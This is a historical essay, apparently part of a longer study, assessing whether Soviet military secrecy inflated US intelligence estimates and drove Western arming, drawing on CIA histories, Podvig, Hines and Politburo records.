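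Satellites could photograph a plant but could not establish whether it made vaccines or biological weapons. Both kinds of plant need fermenters, drying equipment and cold stores, and both keep them indoors. Whether the work was legal depended on what the staff grew, how much, and why, which photographs from above could not show. A small amount of material was also enough to restart production.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter publicly the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for more than a decade some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

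Western agencies learned about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account implied that the programme was about ten times as large as the agencies had believed. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, moved to the United States in 1992 and also described the programme.

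In this case, secrecy led Western governments to underestimate the threat from the programme, which the Soviet Union was still hiding when Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Moscow denied for years that the radar violated the treaty, but in October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it did, as Tsypkin records.

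### The Soviet military's case for secrecy

Some Soviet officers believed secrecy was still useful despite satellites. General A. I. Losev, the mapping chief, held that satellite photographs were not enough without accurate maps. In July 1989 he also argued that a foreign power would find it too difficult and expensive to make its own.

Losev's argument was reasonable in principle. One millimetre on a 1:100,000 map represents 100 metres, and an error of a few hundred metres can decide whether a hardened silo survives. But the United States had already paid for its own maps, and HEXAGON satellites carried a separate mapping camera from 1973 to 1980. The argument was stronger for countries without such satellites, and for details that Soviet military maps recorded but photographs do not reveal, such as how much weight a bridge can bear.

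The army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* made a better case in May 1989. It warned that American intelligence was using glasnost and the INF inspections to gather information. It reasoned that NTM could not give the Americans a full picture of the quality and morale of Soviet troops or of weapons still on the drawing board, so they needed contact with people. Tsypkin takes this as an indirect reply to supporters of the new thinking, who claimed that NTM had made secrecy obsolete.

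The newspaper was right about what satellites missed. A photograph of a barracks does not show whether the conscripts inside can use their equipment, or whether older soldiers are beating them. Outsiders learned about bullying, bad housing and poor training in the Soviet forces mainly because Soviet journalists began to write about them. In July 1990 the navy's monthly journal attacked newspapers for printing articles on military morale. Such articles made the Soviet forces look weaker and so might have calmed Western planners, but the officers in charge had their own reasons to dislike the publicity.

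Satellites revealed even less about intentions. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA study of the agency's Cold War analysis, describes an August 1950 memorandum in which CIA analysts inferred from Soviet preparations that Moscow might feel justified in running a substantial risk of war before the end of that year. Intentions were still hard to judge thirty-five years later, despite better collection. In April 1985, the month after Gorbachev took office, the agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union would make large concessions in arms control to relieve its economic problems. Nothing in the satellite photographs had indicated that Gorbachev, whatever his reasons, would agree in December 1987 to destroy 1,836 missiles in exchange for 859 American ones.

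More openness did not immediately make Soviet intentions clearer. In the 1988 National Intelligence Estimate, a year after the INF Treaty, US intelligence agencies wrote that long-term Soviet goals had become harder to predict because Gorbachev had questioned so many old policies. They recommended waiting for evidence of change in the weapons themselves.

### How much secrecy was left

Satellites could detect silos, missile submarines, bombers, large radars and test sites, and could locate bases and factories. These included nearly all the launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, the forces that worried American planners most. The United States could also learn something about warheads and missile accuracy, though more from telemetry than from photographs. Satellites could not reveal stored missiles, the positions of mobile missiles on patrol, weapons research, biological weapons, troop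 quality or intentions.

It is therefore fair to say that satellites revealed "most of what secrecy protected" about the long-range nuclear force, but not about the Soviet military as a whole. American agencies' estimates of the number of stored SS-20s, for example, had differed by a factor of two before Soviet officials declared the missiles and let Americans count them under the INF Treaty. That disclosure did the Soviet Union little harm, probably because it had agreed to destroy the missiles and had little left to protect, rather than because satellites had already revealed the number.

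## Whether secrecy inflated Western estimates

The US government has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts, so they can be compared with what the Soviet Union built. The forecasts were often too high, but for much of the 1960s they were far too low. When American agencies tried to count the SS-20 missiles they could not see, the highest estimate was the furthest from the truth. That example fits the claim that Western planners usually assumed the worst about whatever satellites missed, but the low forecasts of the 1960s do not.

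### How a worst-case estimate arises

A planner who does not know how many missiles an enemy has can guess too low or too high, with different consequences. Raymond Garthoff, a former US ambassador, reviewed the American military estimates for the CIA volume *Watching the Bear*. He writes that the usual reasoning in Washington was that too low an estimate could lead to defeat, while too high an estimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

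Suppose that each enemy launcher a planner failed to prepare for does nine times as much harm as each one he prepared for needlessly. If p is the chance that his estimate is already high enough, he should keep raising it until 9(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.9. The planners in the launcher example, who prepared for the 90th percentile, therefore acted sensibly if they thought the ratio of harms was nine to one.

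Secrecy widens the range of plausible estimates, but it inflates the estimate planners choose only if they are also cautious. If overestimating and underestimating had been equally harmful, Western planners should have chosen the middle of the range, however wide it was.

Even a cautious planner will underestimate the enemy if the whole range of estimates is too low. That range depends on what the planner thinks the enemy is trying to do.

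Competition for funds among the military services, which supplied much of the intelligence, also influenced the early estimates. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles of its own, usually gave the highest estimates of how many the Soviets had. Garthoff judges that institutional interest influenced the CIA least, though he wrote this in a book the CIA published.

In 1982 CIA analysts discovered another reason Western estimates were too high. The forecast for any single Soviet weapon could be reasonable, but the forecasts together, even the "low" ones, described a force that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to pay for. By 1986 the analysts had developed a correction using thousands of computer simulations. The head of their office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's National Intelligence Estimate, but the estimate went out without it.

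### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Garthoff's figures allow a comparison of forecasts and outcomes over two decades. "Long-range" here means able to reach the United States from Soviet territory.

| Date of forecast | What US agencies expected | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–57 | About 700 medium-range bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| 1955–57 | 700 to 800 long-range bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
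| December 1957 | Up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles | 709 at the peak |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 long-range missiles by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 long-range missiles by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

The forecast of 700 to 800 long-range bombers caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". CIA analysts then lowered the figure using U-2 photographs of Soviet aircraft factories, along with other intelligence, and the alarm was over by 1958. This supports premise 2, since the estimate was high while the factories were hidden and fell once the Americans could see them.

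But in the same years the agencies greatly underestimated Soviet medium-range bombers, which were just as secret. Garthoff argues that American analysts thought mainly about attacks on the United States and assumed Soviet planners did the same, whereas Soviet planners also worried about the American bases and allies near their borders. Secrecy made a large error possible, and the analysts' assumptions determined whether their estimates were too high or too low.

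The "missile gap" followed. Between 1954 and early 1957, US agencies expected the first Soviet long-range missiles to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies then changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast hundreds of missiles soon afterwards. American analysts had become more frightened, although Soviet missile plants were no more secret than before.

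The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of secrecy by boasting of Soviet missiles in speeches and interviews when no one could check his claims. He saw high American estimates as a benefit of secrecy.

The Soviet Union stopped testing long-range missiles for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. The Soviet government had decided to wait for a better missile and had put only a handful of the first type into service. In June 1961 the Air Force still expected as many as 1,450 Soviet missiles by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. Satellite photographs taken during 1961 settled the dispute, and the agencies cut their forecasts sharply that September.

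### Two disclosures that lowered an estimate

In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men and that he would cut them by a third. US agencies had estimated 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, ordered a new study. The military services first submitted figures with an even higher total, but could not justify many of them when the CIA asked for details. The Air Force had been counting aircraft and the Navy had been counting ships, and neither had paid much attention to the number of men. By May all the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

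Khrushchev's announcement worked, even though no inspector had gone to the Soviet Union, because the CIA could easily check it against evidence it already had. The original error came partly from Soviet secrecy and partly from American inattention.

The other disclosure concerned the SS-8, a missile that the Soviet Union began testing in 1961. Khrushchev had said he had a missile that could carry very large bombs, and the SS-8 was the only candidate. By early 1963 the agencies could say only that its warhead weighed either about 3,500 pounds or about 17,500. Two panels of outside scientists favoured the smaller figure, but the Air Force and the DIA would not rule out a much heavier warhead. In November 1964 the Soviet army drove the missile through Moscow in a parade. It was visibly too small to carry more than about 4,000 pounds, and the Air Force and the DIA conceded.

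### The forecasts that were too low

From 1963 to 1968, secrecy about Soviet plans led the agencies to greatly underestimate how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. Even the Air Force, in its 1964 dissent, expected only 600 to 900 missiles by 1970, when the actual number was 1,371. The agencies' counts of missiles already in place were accurate, because satellites could see silos.

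The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a "satisfactory deterrent" and would stop when they had one. In 1964 the analysts wrote that Moscow would not try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was building more than 1,000 long-range missiles.

These forecasts are the clearest evidence against premise 2 as a general rule. They also help explain the overestimates that followed. After the Soviet force outgrew every forecast, American officials began to ask whether Moscow wanted superiority, and analysts became more willing to believe the worst.

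### The 1976 revision of Soviet spending

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent. Its count of Soviet weapons hardly changed. The analysts had learned that these weapons cost far more roubles to make than they had thought, which meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than assumed. Critics of arms control nevertheless presented the doubled figure as a doubling of the threat.

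Secrecy had hidden a weakness in this case. Openness probably could not have settled the matter, because the Soviet state set prices arbitrarily and, according to Garthoff, even Soviet leaders did not know how heavy the burden was. He thinks later CIA estimates of 15 to 17 per cent were still too low.

The agencies also misjudged the trend. From 1976 they believed that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown by only about 2 per cent a year and that spending on new weapons had barely grown.

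### Team B

By the mid-1970s some members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. They wanted outside experts to see the same secret data and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor George H. W. Bush agreed in 1976. The historian Richard Pipes led the main panel, known as Team B, whose members already held a pessimistic view of Soviet aims.

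Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years it might feel strong enough to challenge the West directly. Garthoff reports that almost all of Team B's specific criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet air force to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also described a relentless build-up just after Soviet leaders had reduced the growth of their military spending. Garthoff had argued against this school of thought since the 1970s, but the Backfire figures do not depend on his opinions.

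Team B also considered whether the Soviet navy had found a way to detect American submarines without listening for them. US intelligence had no evidence of such a system. Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous, but no such system appeared. Grossman and Milgrom's inference from silence does not work here, because Team B did not know whether the Soviet government had anything to disclose.

Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, though it encouraged military agencies that already agreed with it. Podvig thinks it had more influence, particularly on the official view of Soviet intentions.

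### The window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s both superpowers had missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each warhead at a different target. One Soviet missile could therefore, in theory, destroy several American missiles in their silos. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 older ones in silos. According to a common calculation of the late 1970s, the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of them by firing 210 of its 1,400 missiles.

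Even after losing its land-based missiles, the United States would still have had its bombers and submarines, which the agencies themselves estimated could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. Pessimists replied that only the land-based missiles could destroy Soviet silos. Without them, they argued, a president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities with the missiles it had held back, so the president might prefer to give in. They expected this "window of vulnerability", as they called it, to begin in the early 1980s and last until new American missiles arrived later in the decade.

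The argument depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance r, its chance of doing so is:

1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose that r is 300 metres, that 85 per cent of missiles work, and that the attacker aims two warheads from different missiles at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos. With a CEP of 250 metres, the attack destroys about 79 per cent of the silos and about 215 survive. With a CEP of 400 metres, it destroys about 47 per cent and about 525 survive.

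*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compared the American estimates with Soviet records from Kataev's papers. The note on mobile missiles also comes from those papers.

| Soviet missiles | US estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, from 1974 | 470 metres, then 400 after 1976 | 650 to 700 metres |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |

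Even the estimate of 470 metres, which Team B thought understated Soviet accuracy, greatly overstated the accuracy of the first missiles. A mistake with larger effects came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of these missiles. American analysts seem to have mistaken the improved versions for a new generation they had not expected until the 1980s, and assigned them the accuracy forecast for that generation. Garthoff also attributes the inflated figures to these tests rather than to Team B. In 1981, the agencies estimated that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would have a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying each silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991.

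Podvig's figures have some weaknesses. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Errors usually grow with distance, so the true accuracy was probably no better than the records suggest. He also had to convert the Soviet measure of accuracy, the largest expected miss, into a CEP.

American agencies also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which engineers measure by the blast pressure a silo can withstand. Published reconstructions put the American estimates at 5,000 pounds per square inch, and at 15,000 to 25,000 for some silos. Kataev's papers show that the strongest Soviet silos were built to withstand 1,500. In 1979 only 24 per cent of the silos met that standard, and 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150. The agencies estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet missiles would survive an American first strike. Podvig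 estimates that about 300 would have survived one in 1979.

These errors would not have happened without secrecy. The agencies knew almost exactly how many missiles the Soviets had, but misjudged missile accuracy and silo strength, which photographs did not show. If Soviet officials had released Kataev's figures and Americans had believed them, there would have been little reason to fear a window of vulnerability.

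It would have been hard to convince Americans that the Soviet figures for missile accuracy were true. A government can prove that a missile is accurate by hitting a target, but a miss proves little, because engineers can miss on purpose. Releasing the figures would also have been dangerous, because the two secrets were what Coe and Vaynman call colocated. The same papers that showed the missiles to be less threatening also showed that two-fifths of the silos were easy to destroy, at a time when Soviet planners feared an American first strike.

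American analysts eventually corrected most of the error without Soviet help. By early 1984 they had reassessed the accuracy of the missiles, and in the next estimate they predicted that Minuteman would become vulnerable in the early 1990s, ten years later than they had previously thought. Soviet secrecy therefore delayed the correction by about six years.

### What Soviet planners said afterwards

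After the Cold War, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals, commissioned interviews with the people who had planned Soviet strategy. John Hines, a former US Army officer and defence analyst, led the study for the contractor BDM and also used the interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). He writes that he began in 1990 and eventually spoke to more than twenty Soviet generals, weapons designers, analysts and party officials. Where he could, he asked everyone the same questions, saw each person alone and returned for further interviews. He also interviewed American officials, including two former defence secretaries.

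Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the Pentagon version with a commentary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In one of the interviews, a general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. When officers asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to press a button, he trembled and asked whether this was definitely only an exercise. A Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

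Secrecy concealed these facts, which would have reassured Washington. But the interviews also revealed facts that would have caused alarm. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, wanted to be able to destroy American missiles before launch, and he resisted spending money on stronger silos. Hines also concludes that Soviet leaders did seek nuclear superiority, mainly because they thought it would make them safer. A full account of Soviet thinking in 1975 would have given both Team B and its opponents evidence to cite.

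Soviet planners wanted the West to assume the worst in one respect. The General Staff studied limited nuclear strikes but kept this secret because it wanted NATO to believe that any use of nuclear weapons would bring a massive response.

The interviews are weaker evidence than documents. The men were recalling events up to 25 years old, and some had reputations to defend. Hines could not get into the relevant archives, and one general, Andrian Danilevich, accounts for about a third of the interview record. Hines concludes that arms manufacturers, more than the General Staff, determined how many missiles the Soviet Union built, but several of the officers he interviewed resented the manufacturers. Burr and Savranskaya note that Andrew Marshall, who directed the office that paid for the study, was not persuaded on this point. Podvig's work with Kataev's papers gives the conclusion some independent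 support, since he too finds that the momentum of the arms industry drove much of the build-up.

### Whether better information would have helped

A rival explanation is that American politics and beliefs about Soviet intentions inflated the estimates, so more information would have changed little. Hines, who worked among Pentagon analysts in the 1980s, gives the best inside evidence for it. He says American analysts could not have known how much power Soviet arms manufacturers had because of Soviet secrecy, but on many other questions they wrote with confidence when their data should at least have made them uncertain.

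Hines thinks many Western analysts of the Soviet Union were really arguing about American strategy. Those who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war said the Soviet Union was already doing so. One senior strategist admitted to Hines that frustration with American policy had influenced how eagerly he promoted this view.

Political pressure sometimes changed the text of an estimate. A paragraph in a 1969 draft stated that the Soviet Union could not hope to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected through an aide, and Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, removed the paragraph without any new information about Soviet weapons. The State Department put it back as a dissent.

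The Soviet view of the United States is even stronger evidence. American budgets, weapons programmes and strategic debates were largely public, and American officials said repeatedly that their aim was to deter. Yet almost all the Soviet officials Hines interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Some concluded this from satellite photographs, which showed American silos close together and poorly protected. They reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Openness about weapons had not prevented a worst-case estimate of intentions. The Soviet fear had some basis, however, because American war plans included a secret option to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed certain.

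Still, the rival explanation does not account for every case. Photographs ended the belief in bomber and missile gaps even though the Air Force had an interest in sustaining it, and the parade in Moscow settled the argument over the SS-8. Information was good for settling how many weapons existed or how large they were, but poor for settling what Soviet leaders wanted or would build next. Premise 2 is therefore true only of present Soviet capabilities that satellites could not see and that Americans had some means of checking, which is a narrower set of facts than its supporters need.

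### Whether the estimates drove Western arming

Premise 3 is true only if inflated estimates led Western governments to buy weapons they would not otherwise have bought. The window of vulnerability is the example that best supports this. Podvig writes that alarm over it opened the way for the MX, a new land-based missile, for the Trident II submarine missile, and eventually for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

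James Noren, a retired CIA economist, and a colleague argued that without the CIA's figures on Soviet spending, Americans would have been more alarmed and US defence budgets much higher. If so, better information restrained American arming, which supports the premise. But Noren had helped to produce such figures, and nobody can test what would have happened without them.

Lower estimates of Soviet military strength often did not lead the United States to buy fewer weapons. Satellites disproved the missile gap in 1961, yet the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers to its forces between 1963 and 1967, about as many as the Soviet Union added in the 1968 to 1972 build-up that alarmed Washington. When the CIA found in 1982 that Soviet military spending was growing at less than half the supposed rate, the Reagan administration did not reconsider its own budget, and Defense Secretary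 Caspar Weinberger stopped mentioning the subject.

Supporters of the MX wanted a land-based missile that could survive a Soviet attack, because they believed that Minuteman silos no longer offered protection. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and recommended putting the MX in the existing Minuteman silos. The government bought the missile even though the original reason for it no longer applied.

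Inflated estimates therefore seem to have helped governments that wanted to arm, but not to have been their main reason for arming. The estimates made weapons programmes easier to defend in Congress, and probably made them larger or earlier. A Soviet leader who corrected them could expect to deprive his opponents in Washington of an argument, but could not count on the United States cancelling weapons.

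The last part of premise 3, that Western arming made the Soviet Union less secure, is easier to support. Hines reports a Soviet calculation that by the early 1980s, before either the MX or the Trident II entered service, greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American nuclear arsenal.

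## What Soviet leaders and officials said about secrecy

According to Premise 4, Soviet leaders understood how secrecy was harming them and chose openness for that reason. The best evidence comes from papers they wrote for one another before a decision, when they had to persuade colleagues who could still refuse. Public statements are weaker evidence, because an official who praises openness after his government has adopted it may only be defending the policy, and memoirs are weaker still.

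### Before the INF Treaty

The Soviet government accepted inspections of its military exercises at the Stockholm talks in September 1986. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the decision to Gorbachev, his inexperienced new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet diplomat at the talks, who together overcame opposition from the military and the KGB, the security service. Hotta describes a good deal of improvisation. Gorbachev wanted better foreign relations from the start but had no concrete plan, and his disarmament programme of January 1986 at first did little to change how Soviet diplomats negotiated. It seems unlikely that the three men worked through anything as orderly as the four premises, though they may have had a rough sense that secrecy was hurting them.

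On 21 November 1986, two months after Stockholm, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a resolution "On Increasing the Openness of the Military Activity of the USSR". Its text has not come to light, but the papers of the arms-control official Vitalii Kataev include a commentary on it by Oleg Beliakov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry. An article from the Hoover Institution, whose archive holds the papers, quotes Beliakov's summary of the Foreign Ministry's case. The ministry thought openness would let Soviet diplomats take up "an offensive position" in international forums and would end hostile speculation about the missing information.

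Soviet diplomats had therefore noticed that foreigners filled gaps in their knowledge with unflattering guesses, which is close to premise 2. Beliakov said that this hurt the Soviet side in debates, but he did not make premise 3's connection between the guesses and Western decisions to buy weapons. Harrison's *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths* draws a similarly limited conclusion, that in the mid-1980s Soviet leaders had begun to regret the harm extreme military secrecy did them "in the international arena".

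*Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987* (Chernyaev, 1987) comes closer to premise 3. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed the long negotiations in Vienna over troops in central Europe, in which the Soviet side had never admitted that it had more troops than NATO. The notes record the argument for admitting it, which was that the Soviet side had been "cunning for 13 years" and that letting the lies stand would cause even more trouble with public opinion. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, also wanted to state the imbalance openly. Gorbachev then reminded his colleagues that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had told him "that they were afraid".

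Gorbachev was thus thinking about Western fear when he discussed whether to publish an unfavourable military fact. Western governments had disputed the Soviet figures throughout the talks, so admitting the fact would not have alarmed them much more. Even so, the Warsaw Pact took another twenty months to publish its tally.

Gorbachev also told the meeting that the Western powers wanted the Soviet Union to exhaust itself by continuing its existing policies, according to an introduction to Chernyaev's notes. A leader who believed this had a good reason to spend less on weapons, but less reason to expect that more Soviet openness would persuade the West to do the same.

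In this evidence from 1985 to 1987, nobody cites American satellites as a reason for accepting inspectors. The record is incomplete, since the November 1986 resolution is missing and Chernyaev took notes at many other meetings. The point may also have gone unwritten because everyone in the room knew it. But supporters of inspection had to overcome the KGB and the General Staff in 1986, and pointing out that the Americans had already photographed the bases would have helped them. Neither Beliakov's commentary nor Chernyaev's notes on the troop figures show anyone doing so.

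### The secret defence budget

The best-documented Soviet argument about secrecy was about military spending, which the government had falsified before. When it joined disarmament talks in Geneva in 1930, Stalin's Politburo decided to publish a figure that was too low, and by 1932 it was hiding two-thirds of the spending under civilian headings. It resumed publishing accurate figures in 1936, when war was threatening and it no longer had anything to gain from lying.

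From the 1960s the Soviet government proposed to the West that both sides cut military spending, and it reported cuts of its own to make the proposals more convincing. By 1980 the official military budget was 17.1 billion roubles, less than Soviet consumers spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. Western estimates for that year ranged from SIPRI's 48.7 billion roubles to the DIA's 107 billion.

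The Politburo asked four men to consider how to carry out the resolution of November 1986: two deputy heads of Gosplan (the state planning agency), a deputy head of the KGB, and Marshal Akhromeev. In April 1987 Beliakov reported that Gosplan thought it "impermissible" to publish the true budget. He suggested making up a figure instead. Officials would look at what the advanced capitalist countries spent per head and as a share of national output, then choose a Soviet total that included the 20 billion roubles already published and was "not worse" (probably meaning "not lower") than the capitalist figures. Officials were afraid that an honest total would look too small for a country that claimed to be the military equal of the United States.

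Kataev believed that Gosplan was speaking for the military and that Akhromeev was the main opponent of disclosure. He recorded four of the marshal's objections:

- Nobody would believe such a low figure. Foreigners would think that the Soviet claim to equal strength was a "bluff", and Soviet citizens would think that their leaders were deceiving them.
- To defend the figure, the government would have to publish much more, including how Soviet wages, material costs and prices differed from those abroad.
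- Foreign customers would learn how little it cost to make Soviet weapons, which the country was selling at world prices for a good profit.
- "Myths" about enormous military spending helped to explain to Soviet citizens why they were poor.

Akhromeev thought that disclosing the secret would be reassuring, but he still wanted to keep it. His position is consistent with the theory of disclosure but not with Premise 4. His first two objections concern Grossman's condition that claims be easy to verify, and the third concerns a drawback unrelated to Western planners. He also valued the high foreign estimates because they supported the Soviet claim to parity, much as Khrushchev had valued the belief in a missile gap.

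In the summer of 1987 officials drafted a memorandum for seven senior men to sign, five of them Politburo members. The seven included the foreign minister, whose own ministry had argued for openness. The memorandum conceded that the published figure of 20 billion roubles was not credible and cited the CIA's estimate that defence took 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output. It also repeated Akhromeev's worry that the true figure was too small to be believed. It proposed to "lift the pressure" on the subject by admitting that the published budget was incomplete and promising a proper comparison with American spending in two or three years, after a reform of Soviet prices.

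So at least some Soviet leaders knew the CIA's estimate, believed it was too high, and decided to leave it uncorrected for the time being. The Central Committee approved this delay on 6 August 1987. On 26 August a deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Petrovskii, admitted publicly that the official budget covered only part of the spending. According to a footnote in Kokeyev and Androsov, Gorbachev promised comparable figures in an article on 17 September. In December he signed the INF Treaty, which let Americans watch a Soviet missile plant for 13 years, but the leadership was still not ready to publish the full spending figure. If Soviet leaders had come to believe that secrecy in general was harmful, they were acting on that belief very unevenly.

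### The Politburo in December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 men. Three weeks later the Politburo discussed how to follow up the speech. The surviving text, *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988), consists of excerpts from a draft record marked "Top Secret".

Gorbachev said that Western sceptics had dismissed the new thinking as talk because "not a single tank" had been withdrawn, and that the announced cuts had changed this. Shevardnadze wanted to let outsiders watch the cuts happen. He complained that the Defence Ministry was trying to water them down:

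- It proposed "permissible" openness, without explaining what that meant, where he wanted as much openness as possible.
- It would apply even this only to withdrawals from allied countries, and apparently not to cuts on Soviet soil.
- It objected to a clause on presenting a withdrawal plan and schedule and discussing them with the allies.
- It would tell the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, about the main lines of military policy but not the actual plans.

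Shevardnadze argued that without openness, opponents abroad would sow doubts about whether the cuts were real, and Soviet policy would suffer "a propaganda defeat". This is a sound argument for openness, but he was trying to protect the effect of one speech, and he said nothing about Western estimates of Soviet forces.

Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov disagreed. He said the Americans did not open everything either, and that some of what Soviet intelligence learned about them could not be bought "for any money in the world". He saw no reason to disclose the whole structure of the remaining units in East Germany just for the sake of glasnost. The ministry would reveal what could be revealed, "but it is not necessary to go all the way". Of parliament, he said that "not everybody should know everything". His point about intelligence has some force, because if American secrets were so valuable to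 Moscow, Soviet secrets were presumably valuable to Washington, despite its satellites.

Gorbachev did not overrule him. He called the dispute a misunderstanding, agreed that the Americans also decided many things in private, and put both ministers on the committee that would finish the resolution.

Gorbachev then argued for secrecy himself. Vitaly Vorotnikov, another Politburo member, had reported that people were asking why the country was disarming on its own. Gorbachev replied that the leadership could not plan the economy without the cuts, but that if it admitted this it would have to explain why. "Today we cannot tell even the Party about it," he said. He thought that revealing defence's share of national income might wipe out the effect of the UN speech. People would call his proposal "rubbish" and tell him to cut military spending by three-quarters. He wanted to wait to reveal the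 share until it was closer to the American one.

Gorbachev feared that the true figure for Soviet military spending was too high to reveal, whereas Akhromeev had feared that it was too low. Either fear made secrecy seem useful. Both men may have been right, because Soviet soldiers and weapons were cheap, so the total in roubles looked small even though it was a large share of what the country produced.

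He also had a strategic reason to hide the economic strain. Earlier in the meeting he had said that many American conservatives believed the Soviet Union was making concessions because it had no alternative, so the United States need offer nothing in return. He granted that there was "some grain of realism in this", but warned that if the incoming Bush administration adopted the view, it would add to the arms race. Publishing the defence burden would have given that view good evidence. He expected the United States to press harder if it learned of a Soviet weakness, which is one of the cases in which openness does harm.

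Gorbachev even concealed part of the troop cut. The real reduction was 600,000 men, not the announced 500,000, because the leadership had added 100,000 construction troops to settle a dispute about drafting students. Shevardnadze wanted to announce the larger number, which would have looked good abroad. Gorbachev refused because the Soviet side maintained that construction troops did not count as soldiers, and he did not want to weaken that position in later comparisons of troop numbers.

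The clearest support for premise 3 came from Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies. He said that "the disappearance of the enemy image" mattered most and that, if it continued, it would undermine the American military-industrial complex and force the Americans to change their approach. So he believed that Western fear sustained Western arming and that Soviet behaviour could reduce that fear. But he was speaking a year after the INF Treaty, and about Soviet policy as a whole, of which secrecy was only a part.

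### The figure of 1989

Gorbachev finally announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles on 30 May 1989. The breakdown that followed in June included 32.6 billion for buying weapons and materials and 15.3 billion for research and development.

| 1989 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending | 77.3 billion roubles | 308.9 billion dollars |
| Share of the state or federal budget | 15.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
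| Share of national output | 8.4 per cent | 5.9 per cent |

The new total met both conditions that Beliakov had set two years earlier. It included the old figure, and it showed the Soviet Union carrying a heavier burden than its rival. This match is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone invented the number. The CIA's analysts called it "a best effort for the present".

The disclosed figure for defence spending was certainly too low. Tsypkin notes that it appeared to leave out military training for boys below conscription age and the compulsory training of reserve officers at hundreds of colleges. He thought it probably also omitted some civil defence spending and the shelters and command posts from which the leadership would have run a nuclear war. The largest omission was the hidden subsidies that kept weapons cheap. The CIA concluded that the true total could be 130 to 160 billion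 roubles, and suspected that the Soviet government itself did not know how large the subsidies were. Dmitri Steinberg, an independent specialist, put the upper limit at 133 billion, or about 15 per cent of national output. If spending was that high, the government had disclosed nearly three-fifths of it.

Steinberg's figure also matters for premise 2 because it is close to the CIA estimate that the seven officials had considered too high in 1987. If the figure is right, secrecy had not inflated the Western estimate of the burden by much, and a full account would have lowered that estimate only slightly.

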